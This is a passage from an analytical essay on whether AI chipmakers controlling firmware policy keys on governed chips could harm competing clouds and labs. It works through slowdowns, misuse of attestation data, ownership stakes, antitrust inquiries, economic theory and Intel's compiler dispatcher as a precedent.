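Every chip would run the same checking code, so an outsider would see only that certain jobs had become slower. The closest precedent is Intel's compiler, which produced programs that ran slower code on rival processors. A *paired test*, which runs the same work twice with only the owner's or maker's identity changed, would catch an update that slowed a chip based on its owner. It would miss a rule that slowed mixture-of-experts models, because they would be equally slow whoever owned the chip. To detect favouritism in such a rule, investigators would need to know what alternatives the vendor considered. It would be suspicious if the vendor had rejected an equally secure check with less overhead, or had its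 engineers speed up the check only for the kinds of work its own business does.

### Use of the data that chips report

A vendor can also gain from an update that makes chips report more without slowing anyone down. For example, the update could add power use, network traffic and memory activity to an attestation that previously covered only location. Petrie and Aarne list these as possible evidence about a workload, and they think a combination of sources might show whether a cluster is doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A vendor with a stake in an AI lab might learn from such reports that a competing lab had begun a large training run. A vendor with a stake in a cloud provider could see which competitors had idle chips and offer their customers a better price.

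Security is a plausible reason for collecting more data, because several independent measurements are harder to fake than one. But attestation can be used to answer a narrow question without revealing other data. If a yes or no would be enough and the update requires raw readings, the vendor should explain why.

In Aarne and Petrie's design, the user can always know what the chip is being asked to verify, so an owner should notice if the checks become more intrusive. But the owner would not know what the vendor did with the results. Somebody would have to inspect the vendor's records to see who had opened the data, and in particular whether its sales or investment staff could open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing detailed logs locally and opening them only after an incident, like the black box on an aeroplane. They also suggest that regulators could receive logs after a delay, when the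 secrets in them would be worth less.

A vendor can collect sensitive information without a policy key. Nvidia has reportedly demanded neoclouds' customer lists, and neoclouds have reason to comply because, as Faisal notes, chip allocation decides which of them grow while chips are scarce. With a policy key, a vendor could demand such information throughout the life of the chip.

### Faults that only rivals suffer from

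The vendor may also harm a competitor by not issuing a fix. Suppose a new firmware version makes chips crash when they use a network card that only one competitor has. Rollback protection would stop that competitor from returning to the old version, and the competitor could not install its own fix without the vendor's signature.

Neglect of competitors' bugs would look like the ordinary backlog that every chipmaker has. Chipmakers sensibly start with the faults that affect the most machines, and their engineers can reproduce a fault more easily on equipment they own. One neglected bug therefore proves very little. A long record of when each fault was reported, how severe it was, how many chips it affected and how long the repair took could show whether competitors waited longer than the chipmaker's own cloud for comparable repairs. The evidence would be stronger still if a competitor had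 supplied a working repair and the chipmaker had declined to sign it without giving a technical reason.

### What a delay or a slowdown could cost

In an invented example, a cloud company has 100,000 chips from a vendor that part-owns one of its competitors. Each chip earns $2.50 an hour, a price assumed for easy arithmetic, and customers rent all of them around the clock. The fleet earns $250,000 an hour, or $2.19 billion a year.

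If the vendor takes 14 days to approve a compulsory update and the chips stand idle in the meantime, the company loses:

100,000 chips × $2.50 × 24 hours × 14 days = **$84 million**

If the vendor instead approves the update at once, but a check in it slows every chip by 5% and revenue falls in proportion, the company loses each year:

100,000 chips × $2.50 × 24 hours × 365 days × 0.05 = **$109.5 million**

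A 5% slowdown over a year loses about 18 days of computing, more than a fortnight's outage does. It is also much easier to overlook. A fortnight's outage across a cloud's entire fleet would be in the news, whereas a 5% loss might be mistaken for the normal overhead of compliance. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a burden would count as significant if it raised costs by 1–2% in typical scenarios, or by 5% if regulations required the hardware.

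If the update affects only part of the fleet, the losses usually shrink in proportion. With 20,000 chips affected, the delay would cost $16.8 million and the slowdown $21.9 million a year. Large training runs can be an exception, because their chips typically exchange results after every step and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. If the 20,000 slower chips were spread among runs that used the whole fleet, all 100,000 would in effect run 5% slower, and the slowdown would again cost $109.5 million a year.

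A slowdown might not cost the company money straight away. If it charges by the hour, it still collects $2.50 an hour for each chip, and its customers need about 5.3% more hours to finish the same work. The company starts to lose money when those customers ask for a discount or move to the vendor's cloud. The vendor's profit is separate from these sums and would depend on how many customers it won and how many chip sales it lost.

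### Would customers notice and leave?

The best reason to doubt that a vendor would try any of this is that large customers would notice and buy their next chips from someone else. These customers have spent billions of dollars on their hardware and employ engineers to get the most out of it.

Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership, introduced in July 2026 to help smaller clouds get credit, offers some support for this view. Nvidia agreed to rent back capacity that the clouds could not sell, in return for a share of their revenue. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), which relays reports from The Wall Street Journal and Reuters, says that Nvidia told some participants to rent only to approved customers. Nvidia also signalled that it would prefer them to spread capacity among several smaller AI firms than to sell it all to one large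 buyer. Some clouds objected that they should choose their own customers, and some Nvidia employees worried about attracting antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia reportedly paused some of the deals within two months. Nvidia disputed this, and a spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* that the new business model was still in place and continued to evolve.

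Even if Nvidia paused nothing, its customers evidently noticed the condition and resisted it. But Nvidia had told them about it, and they could still turn down the deal. A customer that already owns governed chips would be in a weaker position and might not know about such a condition.

Customers would surely notice if their chips stopped working or an approval took two weeks. They could find an unfavourable threshold or exemption in a published ruleset. They would probably measure a slowdown and report it as a bug, but they could not tell favouritism from bad engineering without knowing whether the vendor's own cloud had slowed too. They might never learn that a competitor had seen a rule early or that the vendor had misused their data.

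Not all of Nvidia's customers could leave, either. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, divides the $107.6 billion of data centre sales that Nvidia reported for one quarter into two groups. The biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion and are building their own chips. Neoclouds and AI labs bought $47.5 billion and, by his account, build no competing chips. Many neoclouds also depend on Nvidia for financial support, so they are in no position to threaten to leave. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens the company to a central bank for such firms.

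The threat of losing customers should therefore work well against open restrictions, long delays and blatant thresholds aimed at a big cloud company. It protects neoclouds less, and is weaker against slowdowns, neglected faults and favourable exemptions. It does almost nothing to prevent early notice or misuse of data. Even the biggest customers can only redirect their next order, and the vendor's key still controls the chips they already own. They would tolerate any treatment that cost them less than switching vendors, and a 5% slowdown could easily cost less for a company whose software and staff are built around one vendor's chips.

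## Which chipmakers have businesses to favour, and when would it pay?

A chipmaker that harms a customer risks losing chip sales, and it gains only if it has a share in the business that picks up that customer's trade. Its motive for favouritism therefore depends on what it owns. Google and Huawei own clouds and AI models outright, while Nvidia mostly owns small stakes in other companies and earns several times as much from chips as from those investments.

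### Who owns what

A chipmaker that owns a cloud or an AI lab outright keeps all the profit when a customer switches to that business. A minority shareholder benefits in proportion to its stake, usually because its shares rise in value. A supply deal gives the chipmaker no claim on its partner's profit, though some deals include a cut of revenue or a loan guarantee, which can have a similar effect.

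| Chipmaker | Owns outright | Part-owns | Main supply and finance ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron models, DGX Cloud; Hugging Face, if the purchase closes | OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI, several clouds | Sells to most large clouds and labs, and guarantees some customers' payments |
| Google | Google Cloud, Gemini models | Anthropic | Supplies TPUs to Anthropic |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services, Nova models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Supplies Trainium chips to Anthropic |
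| AMD | No large cloud or leading model | Small stakes, such as in the cloud company Vultr | Supplies OpenAI, which can acquire up to about 10% of AMD |
| Huawei | Huawei Cloud, Pangu models | No major stake in a rival lab known | Sells Ascend chips to other Chinese companies |

Nvidia's wholly owned downstream businesses are small relative to the company. It launched DGX Cloud, a rental service, in 2023, but has reportedly given up on competing directly with the biggest clouds (TechRadar, *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition*). In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models and data. Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).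 Nvidia also backs Reflection AI, a maker of open models, and is in talks to take it over or invest more.

Its minority stakes have grown much faster. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026) values its holdings of listed shares at $42.8 billion and of unlisted securities at $51.2 billion at the end of July, up from a combined $35.1 billion six months earlier. But the labs are now so valuable that even very large sums buy small percentages. Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which bought less than 4% of the company at its valuation then.

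Nvidia's financial guarantees may matter more than its shares. Osmonbekov puts its total credit guarantees at $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports one data centre project in Ohio. OpenAI is to use the data centre, and $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee, Fortune (2026) reported when the companies signed the deal. Nvidia also gets a share of some smaller clouds' revenue through its AI Compute Partnership. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026), the first two deals together covered up to 210,000 chips, and nobody has disclosed the percentages.

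Nvidia's deal with Groq affects its incentives differently, because Groq designed competing chips. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology for *inference* (running trained models) and hired Groq's founder and several other executives. Stan values the deal at $20 billion, and Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, at $17 billion. If Groq now competes less vigorously, customers unhappy with Nvidia have one fewer alternative.

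Google has more to favour. It owns Gemini and rents TPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs. Google also owns part of Anthropic. The stake was 14%, without voting rights, according to court documents that the New York Times reported on in March 2025, but it has probably changed as Anthropic has raised more money. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, disclosed orders from Anthropic for about $21 billion of TPU systems. This suggests that more of the chips will run outside Google's own data centres, where a policy key would matter most.

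Amazon's position is similar but more complicated, because it has stakes in two labs that compete with each other and with its own Nova models. By the end of 2024 it had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and in 2025 it built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium chips for the lab. In February 2026 it also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

AMD's deal with OpenAI could make OpenAI a part-owner of AMD, not the reverse. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it takes delivery and AMD's share price rises. AMD gets no part of OpenAI's profit. It would like OpenAI to do well because OpenAI buys its chips, but that is true of any big customer.

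Huawei may have the strongest motive of the five. It owns its cloud and models outright, and it sells Ascend chips to Chinese companies that have trouble buying American ones. Alibaba and Tencent run competing clouds and would have good reason to worry about a Huawei policy key, though Alibaba at least designs some chips of its own. There is no public evidence that Huawei has used signed updates against competitors.

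### What the authorities are asking Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden was president. Investigators are looking at its deals and shareholdings, and at whether it has pressured customers when selling them chips. According to Stan, relaying a Reuters report from October 2026, officials are now also asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, as Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* points out, so the purchase would put Nvidia in competition with more of its customers.

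The Justice Department is separately examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks this may be hard to prove, because merger law is mostly about who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't change that. Officials could seek fines but are unlikely to unwind the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system promoting innovation, which does not explain why it chose that structure.

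France's competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, then opened a case on Nvidia itself. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned of the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Its chief investigator said in July 2026 that the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

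Neither authority had announced a finding against Nvidia when the reports of these inquiries appeared. None of the reported questions concerns signing keys. The subpoenas Nvidia received around the start of December 2026 concern chip smuggling rather than competition, and prosecutors are treating it as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

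### Why a monopolist might leave its customers alone

Many economists would initially doubt that a chipmaker gains anything by harming its customers, mainly because of the *single-monopoly-profit* argument. Under this argument, a monopolist can take all the available profit through the price of its own product. Scholars at the University of Chicago developed the argument from the 1950s, and the lawyer Robert Bork popularised it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

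Suppose customers will pay $2.50 for an hour on a chip, and a cloud spends $0.50 an hour on electricity, buildings and staff. If there is only one chipmaker and many similar clouds compete, the chipmaker can charge them the equivalent of $2.00 an hour, and they will just cover their costs. If the chipmaker instead drives them all out of business and runs the chips itself, it collects $2.50, spends $0.50 and has the same $2.00 left. If one of the clouds was better run and spent only $0.40, the chipmaker should want that cloud to thrive, because the chipmaker could charge it as much as $2.10.

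The argument helps explain why so many companies supply their competitors without much trouble. Samsung, for example, sells screens to Apple, although both make phones. But the argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI chips.

One is that the chipmaker charges as much as its customers are willing to pay. When customers queue for chips, the price is probably lower than some of them would pay. Nvidia might hold prices down to keep customers' goodwill or to avoid attention from competition authorities. That leaves some of the profit with the cloud companies, and a chipmaker with its own cloud could capture it by taking their customers. Some profit also stays with customers when some buyers can earn more from a chip than others. If an AI lab can earn $10 from an hour on a chip and most other buyers can earn only $3, a price the others can afford leaves the lab with a large profit.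 A chipmaker that owned a competing lab would have a reason to pursue that profit.

The argument also assumes that customers pose no threat to the chip business. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips but also design their own. The economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 how a monopolist can profit by weakening firms in a neighbouring market if those firms might otherwise grow to challenge its monopoly. By this logic, Nvidia could gain by helping neoclouds take business from Google and Amazon, even if it owned no stake in them, because neoclouds will keep buying its chips.

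A further problem is that the chipmaker can use a policy key after the customer has paid. By then it can't raise the price of those chips, but it can still use the key to move business to its own cloud. Buyers who foresaw this would offer less for the chips. If they expected a 5% slowdown, they would want a discount of at least about 5%. Even a chipmaker that didn't intend to misuse the key would then lose money, because its customers couldn't be sure of that. This gives it a commercial reason to share control of the key with someone they trust.

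### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from harming its rivals without driving any of them out of business, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They contrasted raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit straight away, because they will charge more or sell less. The strategy can pay even if it raises the company's own costs, roughly as long as the market price rises by more than the company's average cost.

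In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused large mining companies and the miners' union of agreeing to impose a high wage on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton of coal, so the same wage was a heavier burden on small mines. A compulsory check on AI chips could put a chipmaker's rivals at a similar disadvantage if it mostly slowed the kinds of work they do.

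Suppose such a check adds 10 cents per chip-hour to rival clouds' costs but only 2 cents to those of the chipmaker's own cloud. If the market price rises by 8 cents, the chipmaker's cloud earns 6 cents more on each chip-hour it sells. With 50,000 chips in constant use, that comes to $26.3 million a year, even if no customer switches.

Later research looked more closely at suppliers that compete with their own customers. Economists say such a supplier engages in *sabotage* when it makes its product worse or more costly for those customers to use without changing the price. Much of this work concerned American telephone companies. Long-distance carriers could reach most homes only through a local company's network, and regulators limited what the local company could charge for access. In the 1990s local companies wanted to offer long-distance calls too, and regulators worried that these companies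 would give competing carriers worse connections or make them wait longer.

The economists disagreed. Nicholas Economides (1998) found that the local monopolist would want to degrade its rivals' service even if its own long-distance business was less efficient than theirs. David Sibley and Dennis Weisman (1998) found that a monopolist with only a small share of the long-distance market might have no reason to do so, because it earned more from selling access. David Mandy (2000) compared such models and concluded that whether degrading service was profitable depended on profit margins and on how many customers would switch.

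No regulator caps the price of AI chips, so chipmakers lack the main reason telephone companies had for sabotaging rivals. Nvidia looks most like the company in Sibley and Weisman's model, because it has a huge business supplying others and a small one competing with them.

### A test of whether harm pays

A simple version of the calculation compares what the chipmaker gains in the downstream market with what it loses in chip sales. Harming a rival pays if:

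**diverted sales × profit margin × ownership share > lost chip sales × profit per chip**

Diverted sales are the revenue that moves from the harmed rival to the chipmaker's own or part-owned business. Revenue that moves to a third company does not count, because the chipmaker does not benefit from it.

In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker slows a rival cloud's chips, and $50 million of that cloud's business moves to a cloud the chipmaker partly or wholly owns. That is a little under half of the $109.5 million a year that a 5% slowdown cost the imaginary company with 100,000 chips. At a profit margin of 30%, the diverted business earns $15 million. The chipmaker gets all of that profit if it owns the whole cloud, but only $1.5 million if it owns 10%.

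The angry customer then buys 1,000 fewer chips, which costs the chipmaker $20 million at a profit of $20,000 per chip. (At the 74.8% gross margin in the quarterly results Nvidia published in November 2026, such a chip would sell for about $26,700.) The harm doesn't pay for either owner. A full owner would break even at 750 lost chip sales, and a 10% owner at 75.

The chipmaker loses less when chips are scarce, because waiting customers will buy most of the chips that the harmed customer no longer wants. If they take 950 of the 1,000, the chipmaker loses only 50 sales, worth $1 million.

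| | Gain from diverted business | Net result if nobody else buys the 1,000 chips | Net result if others buy 950 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 100% of the cloud | $15 million | −$5 million | +$14 million |
| Owns 10% of the cloud | $1.5 million | −$18.5 million | +$0.5 million |

If buyers in the queue take all 1,000 chips, the chipmaker loses nothing, and even a tiny stake makes the harm profitable. A chipmaker that fully owns the business breaks even if other buyers take a quarter of the chips, while one with a 10% stake needs them to take 92.5%.

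Chips have been scarce for some time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "Cloud GPUs are sold out" in the company's November 2025 results (Nvidia, 2025), and demand was still strong a year later. Scarcity is a good reason to take the risk more seriously now than in an ordinary market, but it also limits the gain. If every cloud is full, the chipmaker's cloud has no room for the customers it diverts, unless the chipmaker gives itself more chips. A customer that moves its software to another company's chips during the shortage may also not come back when it ends, and each lost order will then cost the chipmaker the full $20,000.

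The guess of 1,000 lost sales may also be too low. A cloud with 100,000 chips might replace a quarter of them each year. If it discovered what the chipmaker had done and bought all 25,000 replacements elsewhere, the chipmaker would lose $500 million a year. Other customers might leave too. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter to October 2026. At its overall gross margin, losing 1% of those sales would cost about $800 million in one quarter, more than fifty times what a full owner gains in the example. Open favouritism would therefore be a very bad bet for Nvidia. A slowdown that nobody could trace might still pay, since few customers would leave over it.

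### Share prices, guarantees and overlapping stakes

The simple test includes only one year of profit from diverted business. That may be about right for a cloud provider, but investors often value a fast-growing AI lab at many times its annual revenue. If they valued a lab at 20 times revenue, an extra $50 million of revenue would add $1 billion to its value, and a chipmaker that owned 10% of the lab would gain $100 million on paper. The harm would then be worthwhile for the chipmaker even if it lost $20 million in chip sales.

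This objection has some force, because paper gains have been a large part of Nvidia's income. In its filing for the six months to July 2026, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on equity securities, equal to about a fifth of its operating profit. But share prices depend on many things a chipmaker cannot control, and the gains fell to $1.8 billion in the next quarter, according to Osmonbekov. An executive who chose to harm a customer would be giving up fairly predictable chip sales for a gain that might never appear.

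A share of revenue creates a stronger motive than an equal share of profit. If $50 million of business is diverted, 10% of the revenue is $5 million, compared with $1.5 million for 10% of the profit. A payment guarantee can create an even stronger motive. If Nvidia had to pay the full $105 billion when OpenAI defaulted on the Ohio data centre, a one percentage point rise in the chance of default would increase Nvidia's expected loss by about $1 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, since Nvidia might not have to pay the full amount and could rent the data centre to someone else. Even so, Nvidia has a larger interest in OpenAI's finances than its shareholding alone would give it.

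Overlapping stakes weaken a chipmaker's incentive to favour one lab over another. If it owns 5% of each of two labs and moves business from one to the other, it gains on one investment what it loses on the other, as long as the labs have similar margins. Fortune (2025) quoted Huang as saying, in defence of Nvidia's investments, "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI." His point was that all the top models run on Nvidia's chips, but the remark also suggests why Nvidia would have little to gain from favouring one of these labs over another. Nvidia could still gain from favouring them over a lab in which it has no stake.

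Google's financial interests overlap only partly with Anthropic's. Suppose Google diverted $50 million of business from Anthropic to Gemini, and both had margins of 30%. Google would gain $15 million in profit from Gemini, but with a 14% stake in Anthropic, it would bear $2.1 million of Anthropic's lost profit. Its net gain would be $12.9 million before any loss of TPU business. A minority stake in a rival therefore only slightly reduces the motive to harm it.

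### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, applied much the same theory to Nvidia in December 2021. It sued to stop Nvidia buying Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms, including several of Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia had agreed in 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, for $40 billion.

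The FTC alleged that Nvidia would have the ability and the incentive to use Arm's technology against its rivals. It named three types of product in which Nvidia competed with them: processors for cloud companies, advanced networking chips for data centres and driver-assistance systems for cars. Nvidia could have done this without refusing anyone a licence, because Arm's customers also depend on its technical support. The FTC also expected Arm to lose interest in developing new features that would help Nvidia's competitors.

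Arm's customers routinely share confidential plans with it because they need its help to design their products and fix faults in them. The FTC also argued in its complaint that the merger would give Nvidia access to this information and make Nvidia's rivals less willing to share it. An AI chipmaker that received detailed attestations from its customers would be in a similar position.

Nvidia said it would keep Arm's licences open to everyone and protect customers' information. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges, before the case went to trial. The FTC took the theory seriously enough to sue, but no judge ruled on it. The FTC would also have had to prove only that the merger was likely to harm competition, not that Nvidia had already harmed anyone.

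Favouring its own products would have been more likely to raise Nvidia's profits if it had owned Arm than it is with its chips today. Arm had sales of about $2 billion a year, far less than Nvidia earned from its own products. Nvidia could have lost some of Arm's licence fees and still made more money overall if its rivals' customers had switched to it. If Nvidia used a policy key to favour its own businesses, it would risk its main source of profit to help businesses in which it mostly has small stakes. Google's position is more like the Arm case, because it earns much more from its own services than from supplying chips to other companies.

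The FTC's concern about secrets does apply to Nvidia. If Nvidia passed a customer's plans to a company it part-owns, it would lose chip sales only if the customer found out, so even a small stake could make sharing them worthwhile.

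## What did Intel's compiler do to rival processors?

For about fifteen years, programs built with Intel's software tools often ran slower than they needed to on processors made by AMD and VIA, a small Taiwanese company. The tools read the maker's name from each chip and usually reserved the fastest code for Intel's chips. This is the closest precedent for a policy update that quietly slows a competitor.

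### How a program chose its code

A *compiler* translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Programmers also use *libraries* of ready-made code, for example to multiply large tables of numbers. Intel supplied both. Agner Fog, a Danish computer scientist who publishes manuals on making software run faster, wrote in *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* (2009) that many programmers considered Intel's compiler the best on the market. He thought Intel made no profit on the compiler and offered it to help sell processors.

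Intel, AMD and VIA all made *x86* processors, which understand the same basic instructions. Over the years Intel added sets of instructions that do more work at once, and AMD and VIA adopted most of them. With SSE2, for instance, a chip can do four additions in one instruction. SSE3 and AVX came later.

A software company wants its program to run on old chips but also to be fast on new ones. The compiler can therefore put several versions of the same code into the program, each for a different instruction set. When the program runs, a small routine called a *CPU dispatcher* picks one. Every modern x86 chip reports which instruction sets it supports, so a fair dispatcher needs only one rule:

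```
run the fastest version whose instructions this chip supports
```

Intel's dispatcher usually worked more like this:

```
if the maker's name is "GenuineIntel":
    run the fastest version whose instructions this chip supports
otherwise:
    run the basic version
```

An AMD chip identifies its maker as "AuthenticAMD", so it ran the basic version of the code even if it supported every instruction in the fastest one. In 32-bit programs, the basic version was often limited to the instructions of the 386, an Intel processor from 1985. The program still gave the right answers but ran more slowly.

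Some of Intel's tools treated all makers' processors alike. Fog tested versions from 2004 to 2010 and found that one library, Intel Performance Primitives, was fair in every version he tried. The Math Kernel Library (MKL) was unfair in 2004, fair in two versions from 2006, and unfair again in 64-bit programs from 2008. So Intel knew how to write a fair dispatcher, but the inconsistency also makes it harder to believe that the unfair treatment was part of one company-wide plan.

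### Tests with a changed name

The best way to show that the maker's name matters is to change it and leave everything else alone. AMD and Intel don't let software change the name their chips report, but VIA did on its Nano processor. VIA had needed this feature because 64-bit Windows would run only on processors from makers it recognised. In January 2010 Fog published a small program that used the feature, so the same chip could be tested under different names.

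AMD's own maths library was among the affected products. Fog ran its functions on a Nano and found three that were about 6%, 8% and 15% faster when the chip was set to identify itself as an Intel. Many others showed little or no difference. AMD had built this version of the library with an Intel compiler and was distributing Intel's dispatcher to its own customers. Fog traced the 15% gap to a logarithm function from Intel, which ran SSE3 code on Intel chips and SSE2 code on all others.

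The effect was larger in Mathcad, a maths program that many universities use. Fog timed a series of matrix inversions on the same Nano processor, set to report six different identities in turn.

| Identity the chip reported | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| VIA Nano (its real identity) | 69.6 |
| AMD Opteron | 68.7 |
| Intel Core 2 | 44.7 |
| Intel Atom | 73.9 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 33.2 |
| An Intel model that does not exist | 69.5 |

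The chip ran more than twice as fast when it was identified as a Pentium 4. It ran no faster as the made-up Intel model than as the AMD one, so the dispatcher must have checked the model as well as the maker. The Core 2 also didn't get the best code, although it was newer than the Pentium 4. Mathcad was using a 2004 copy of MKL, which predated the Core 2.

In Mathematica, another maths program, the Nano scored 26.9% better on elementary functions when it was identified as an Intel chip than under any other name. But its overall score as an Intel was only about 3% higher than under its real name and 1% higher than as an AMD. A large penalty on one type of calculation can almost disappear in a program's overall score, so an ordinary user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

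A paired test doesn't show who is responsible for a difference. Matlab, another maths program, ran some tasks much faster when VIA's Nano identified itself as an Intel chip, but Fog found that Matlab's own settings caused most of the gap. They specified suitable libraries for Intel and AMD chips but only a default for VIA chips. Fog could fix this by editing two files.

The cause of another well-known result is still unclear. In 2008 the news site Ars Technica ran PCMark 2005, a commercial speed test, on a VIA Nano. The memory score rose by 10% when the chip identified itself as an AMD and by 47% when it identified itself as an Intel, javy_tahu reported in *PCMark Memory Benchmark Favors GenuineIntel*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot. Ars Technica doubted that sloppy programming was to blame, because AMD and VIA chips had supported the relevant instructions before the test's last update.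 Several Slashdot readers suspected Intel's compiler, which could account for some of the gap. But Intel's dispatcher normally treated AMD and VIA chips alike, so it would not explain why the score also rose under the AMD name.

### Intel's explanation

Fog complained to Intel in January 2007. Intel's engineers replied that they had designed the dispatcher to give the best results on both Intel and AMD processors. They admitted that the current compiler did not use SSE3 on AMD chips, because Intel had developed that version before AMD supported SSE3, but said the next version would fix this. Fog found that the dispatcher did not use SSE or SSE2 on AMD chips either, and that nothing had changed almost three years later.

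The engineers also argued more generally that Intel enabled fast code only on processors it had checked, because it wanted its customers' programs to keep working for many years. They said even new Intel processors might not run the fast code until the compiler was updated.

This makes some sense, since two chips can report the same instruction set and still behave differently. In 2012 a reader of Fog's blog described a volunteer computing project whose new AVX program worked on Intel's chips but failed on AMD's. The reader thought the project had used a different company's compiler, and the fault may have been in the program. But a compiler maker that had seen such failures might well be wary of chips it hadn't tested.

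Fog replied that Intel had made sure its own new chips would pass the check. If Intel really approved processors model by model, an old program should have run slowly on the newest Intel processors. When he tested this, the program ran the fast code, because Intel had given the new processors a family number that old software already recognised. An AMD chip could not pass this way, however good it was.

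Another of Fog's findings is even harder to explain as caution. By 2012 one Intel library had functions that only chips with AVX could use, so any chip using them was certain to support AVX. Intel still included two AVX versions, a better one for its own chips and a worse one for other makers' chips. Fog timed both versions on an AMD processor by having it calculate the cosines of eight numbers. In 64-bit mode, the version for other makers' chips took 128 clock cycles and the version for Intel's chips took 101. In 32-bit mode the difference was slight (112 against 108).

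Intel gave other arguments in its formal answer to the FTC's lawsuit. It said that it had a single-digit share of the compiler market, and that AMD's chips had lacked the necessary instructions when Intel first released its optimisations. It also said that software built with its compilers consistently ran faster on other makers' chips than software built with competing compilers.

Fog's tests lend that last claim some support. Intel's compiler tied for first place with the free GNU compiler for Linux, and no other Windows compiler matched it. An AMD owner could therefore have been better off with Intel's compiler than with another compiler, but worse off than with a fair version of Intel's. Whether Intel harmed that owner depends on which of these two alternatives its compiler is compared with.

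People outside Intel have disagreed about this too. *How To Use MKL with AMD Ryzen and Threadripper CPU's (Effectively)*, a guide from the workstation builder Puget Systems, argues in one paragraph that Intel "has every right to do that" with software it had worked hard to develop. The author later added that this was one of the things he most regretted writing. The argument seems right about optimisations that Intel would have had to write specially for AMD. It is less convincing about the check on the maker's name, because Intel could have treated AMD fairly just by leaving the check out.

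### Who noticed, and who could have

The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2009) alleged that Intel redesigned its compiler and libraries around 2003 because it was worried about AMD's new server processor, the Opteron. The complaint also accused Intel of misleading software developers who asked why their programs ran slower on other chips. According to the FTC, the public blamed AMD's processors for the slower performance. The FTC also said that several organisations built standard speed tests with Intel's tools, and that Intel then advertised the results. The FTC never had to prove these allegations. Intel denied them, and Intel (2009) said in a press statement that it had "competed fairly and lawfully".

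Some programmers worked out what was happening early, and Fog lists complaints to Intel from 2004 and 2005. He offered the story to several computer magazines, but none wanted it, and he suspected that they were afraid of losing Intel's advertising. Fog's tests show that the problem still existed when the FTC sued in December 2009, although the hardware review site AnandTech believed at the time that it had "been resolved for quite some time".

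This is evidence against the idea that customers would quickly notice favouritism and leave. AMD had skilled engineers and strong reason to check, yet it still shipped Intel's dispatcher in one of its own libraries. But responsibility was unusually scattered. A software company chose the compiler, its customers owned the AMD chips, and neither normally compared the fast code with the slow code. A cloud company would probably notice a slowdown in its own AI chips much sooner.

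Intel also had a stronger motive than most AI chipmakers would have. According to the FTC, its microprocessor business brought in more than $27 billion in 2008, while its compiler was a minor product. Even if angry developers had all stopped buying the compiler, a small gain in processor sales would have made up for it. Nvidia, by contrast, would be risking its main business to protect a sideline if it misused a policy key.

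### What the settlements required

Intel settled with AMD in November 2009 and paid it $1.25 billion. The agreement ended all the legal disputes between the companies, including patent claims, so the sum is a poor measure of how much harm the compiler did. Intel also promised not to put any "Artificial Performance Impairment" into its products. The term covered only a deliberate engineering or design action by Intel to degrade an AMD product, and only if the harm did not result from some benefit to an Intel product. A failure to act didn't count, and Intel had no duty to optimise anything for AMD.

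People who agreed about the facts could still disagree about whether the dispatcher broke this promise. Fog thought checking the maker's name was clearly an action. One of his readers replied that Intel might merely have failed to optimise for a chip it didn't make. AMD would presumably also have needed evidence of what Intel intended, and most of that would be in Intel's files.

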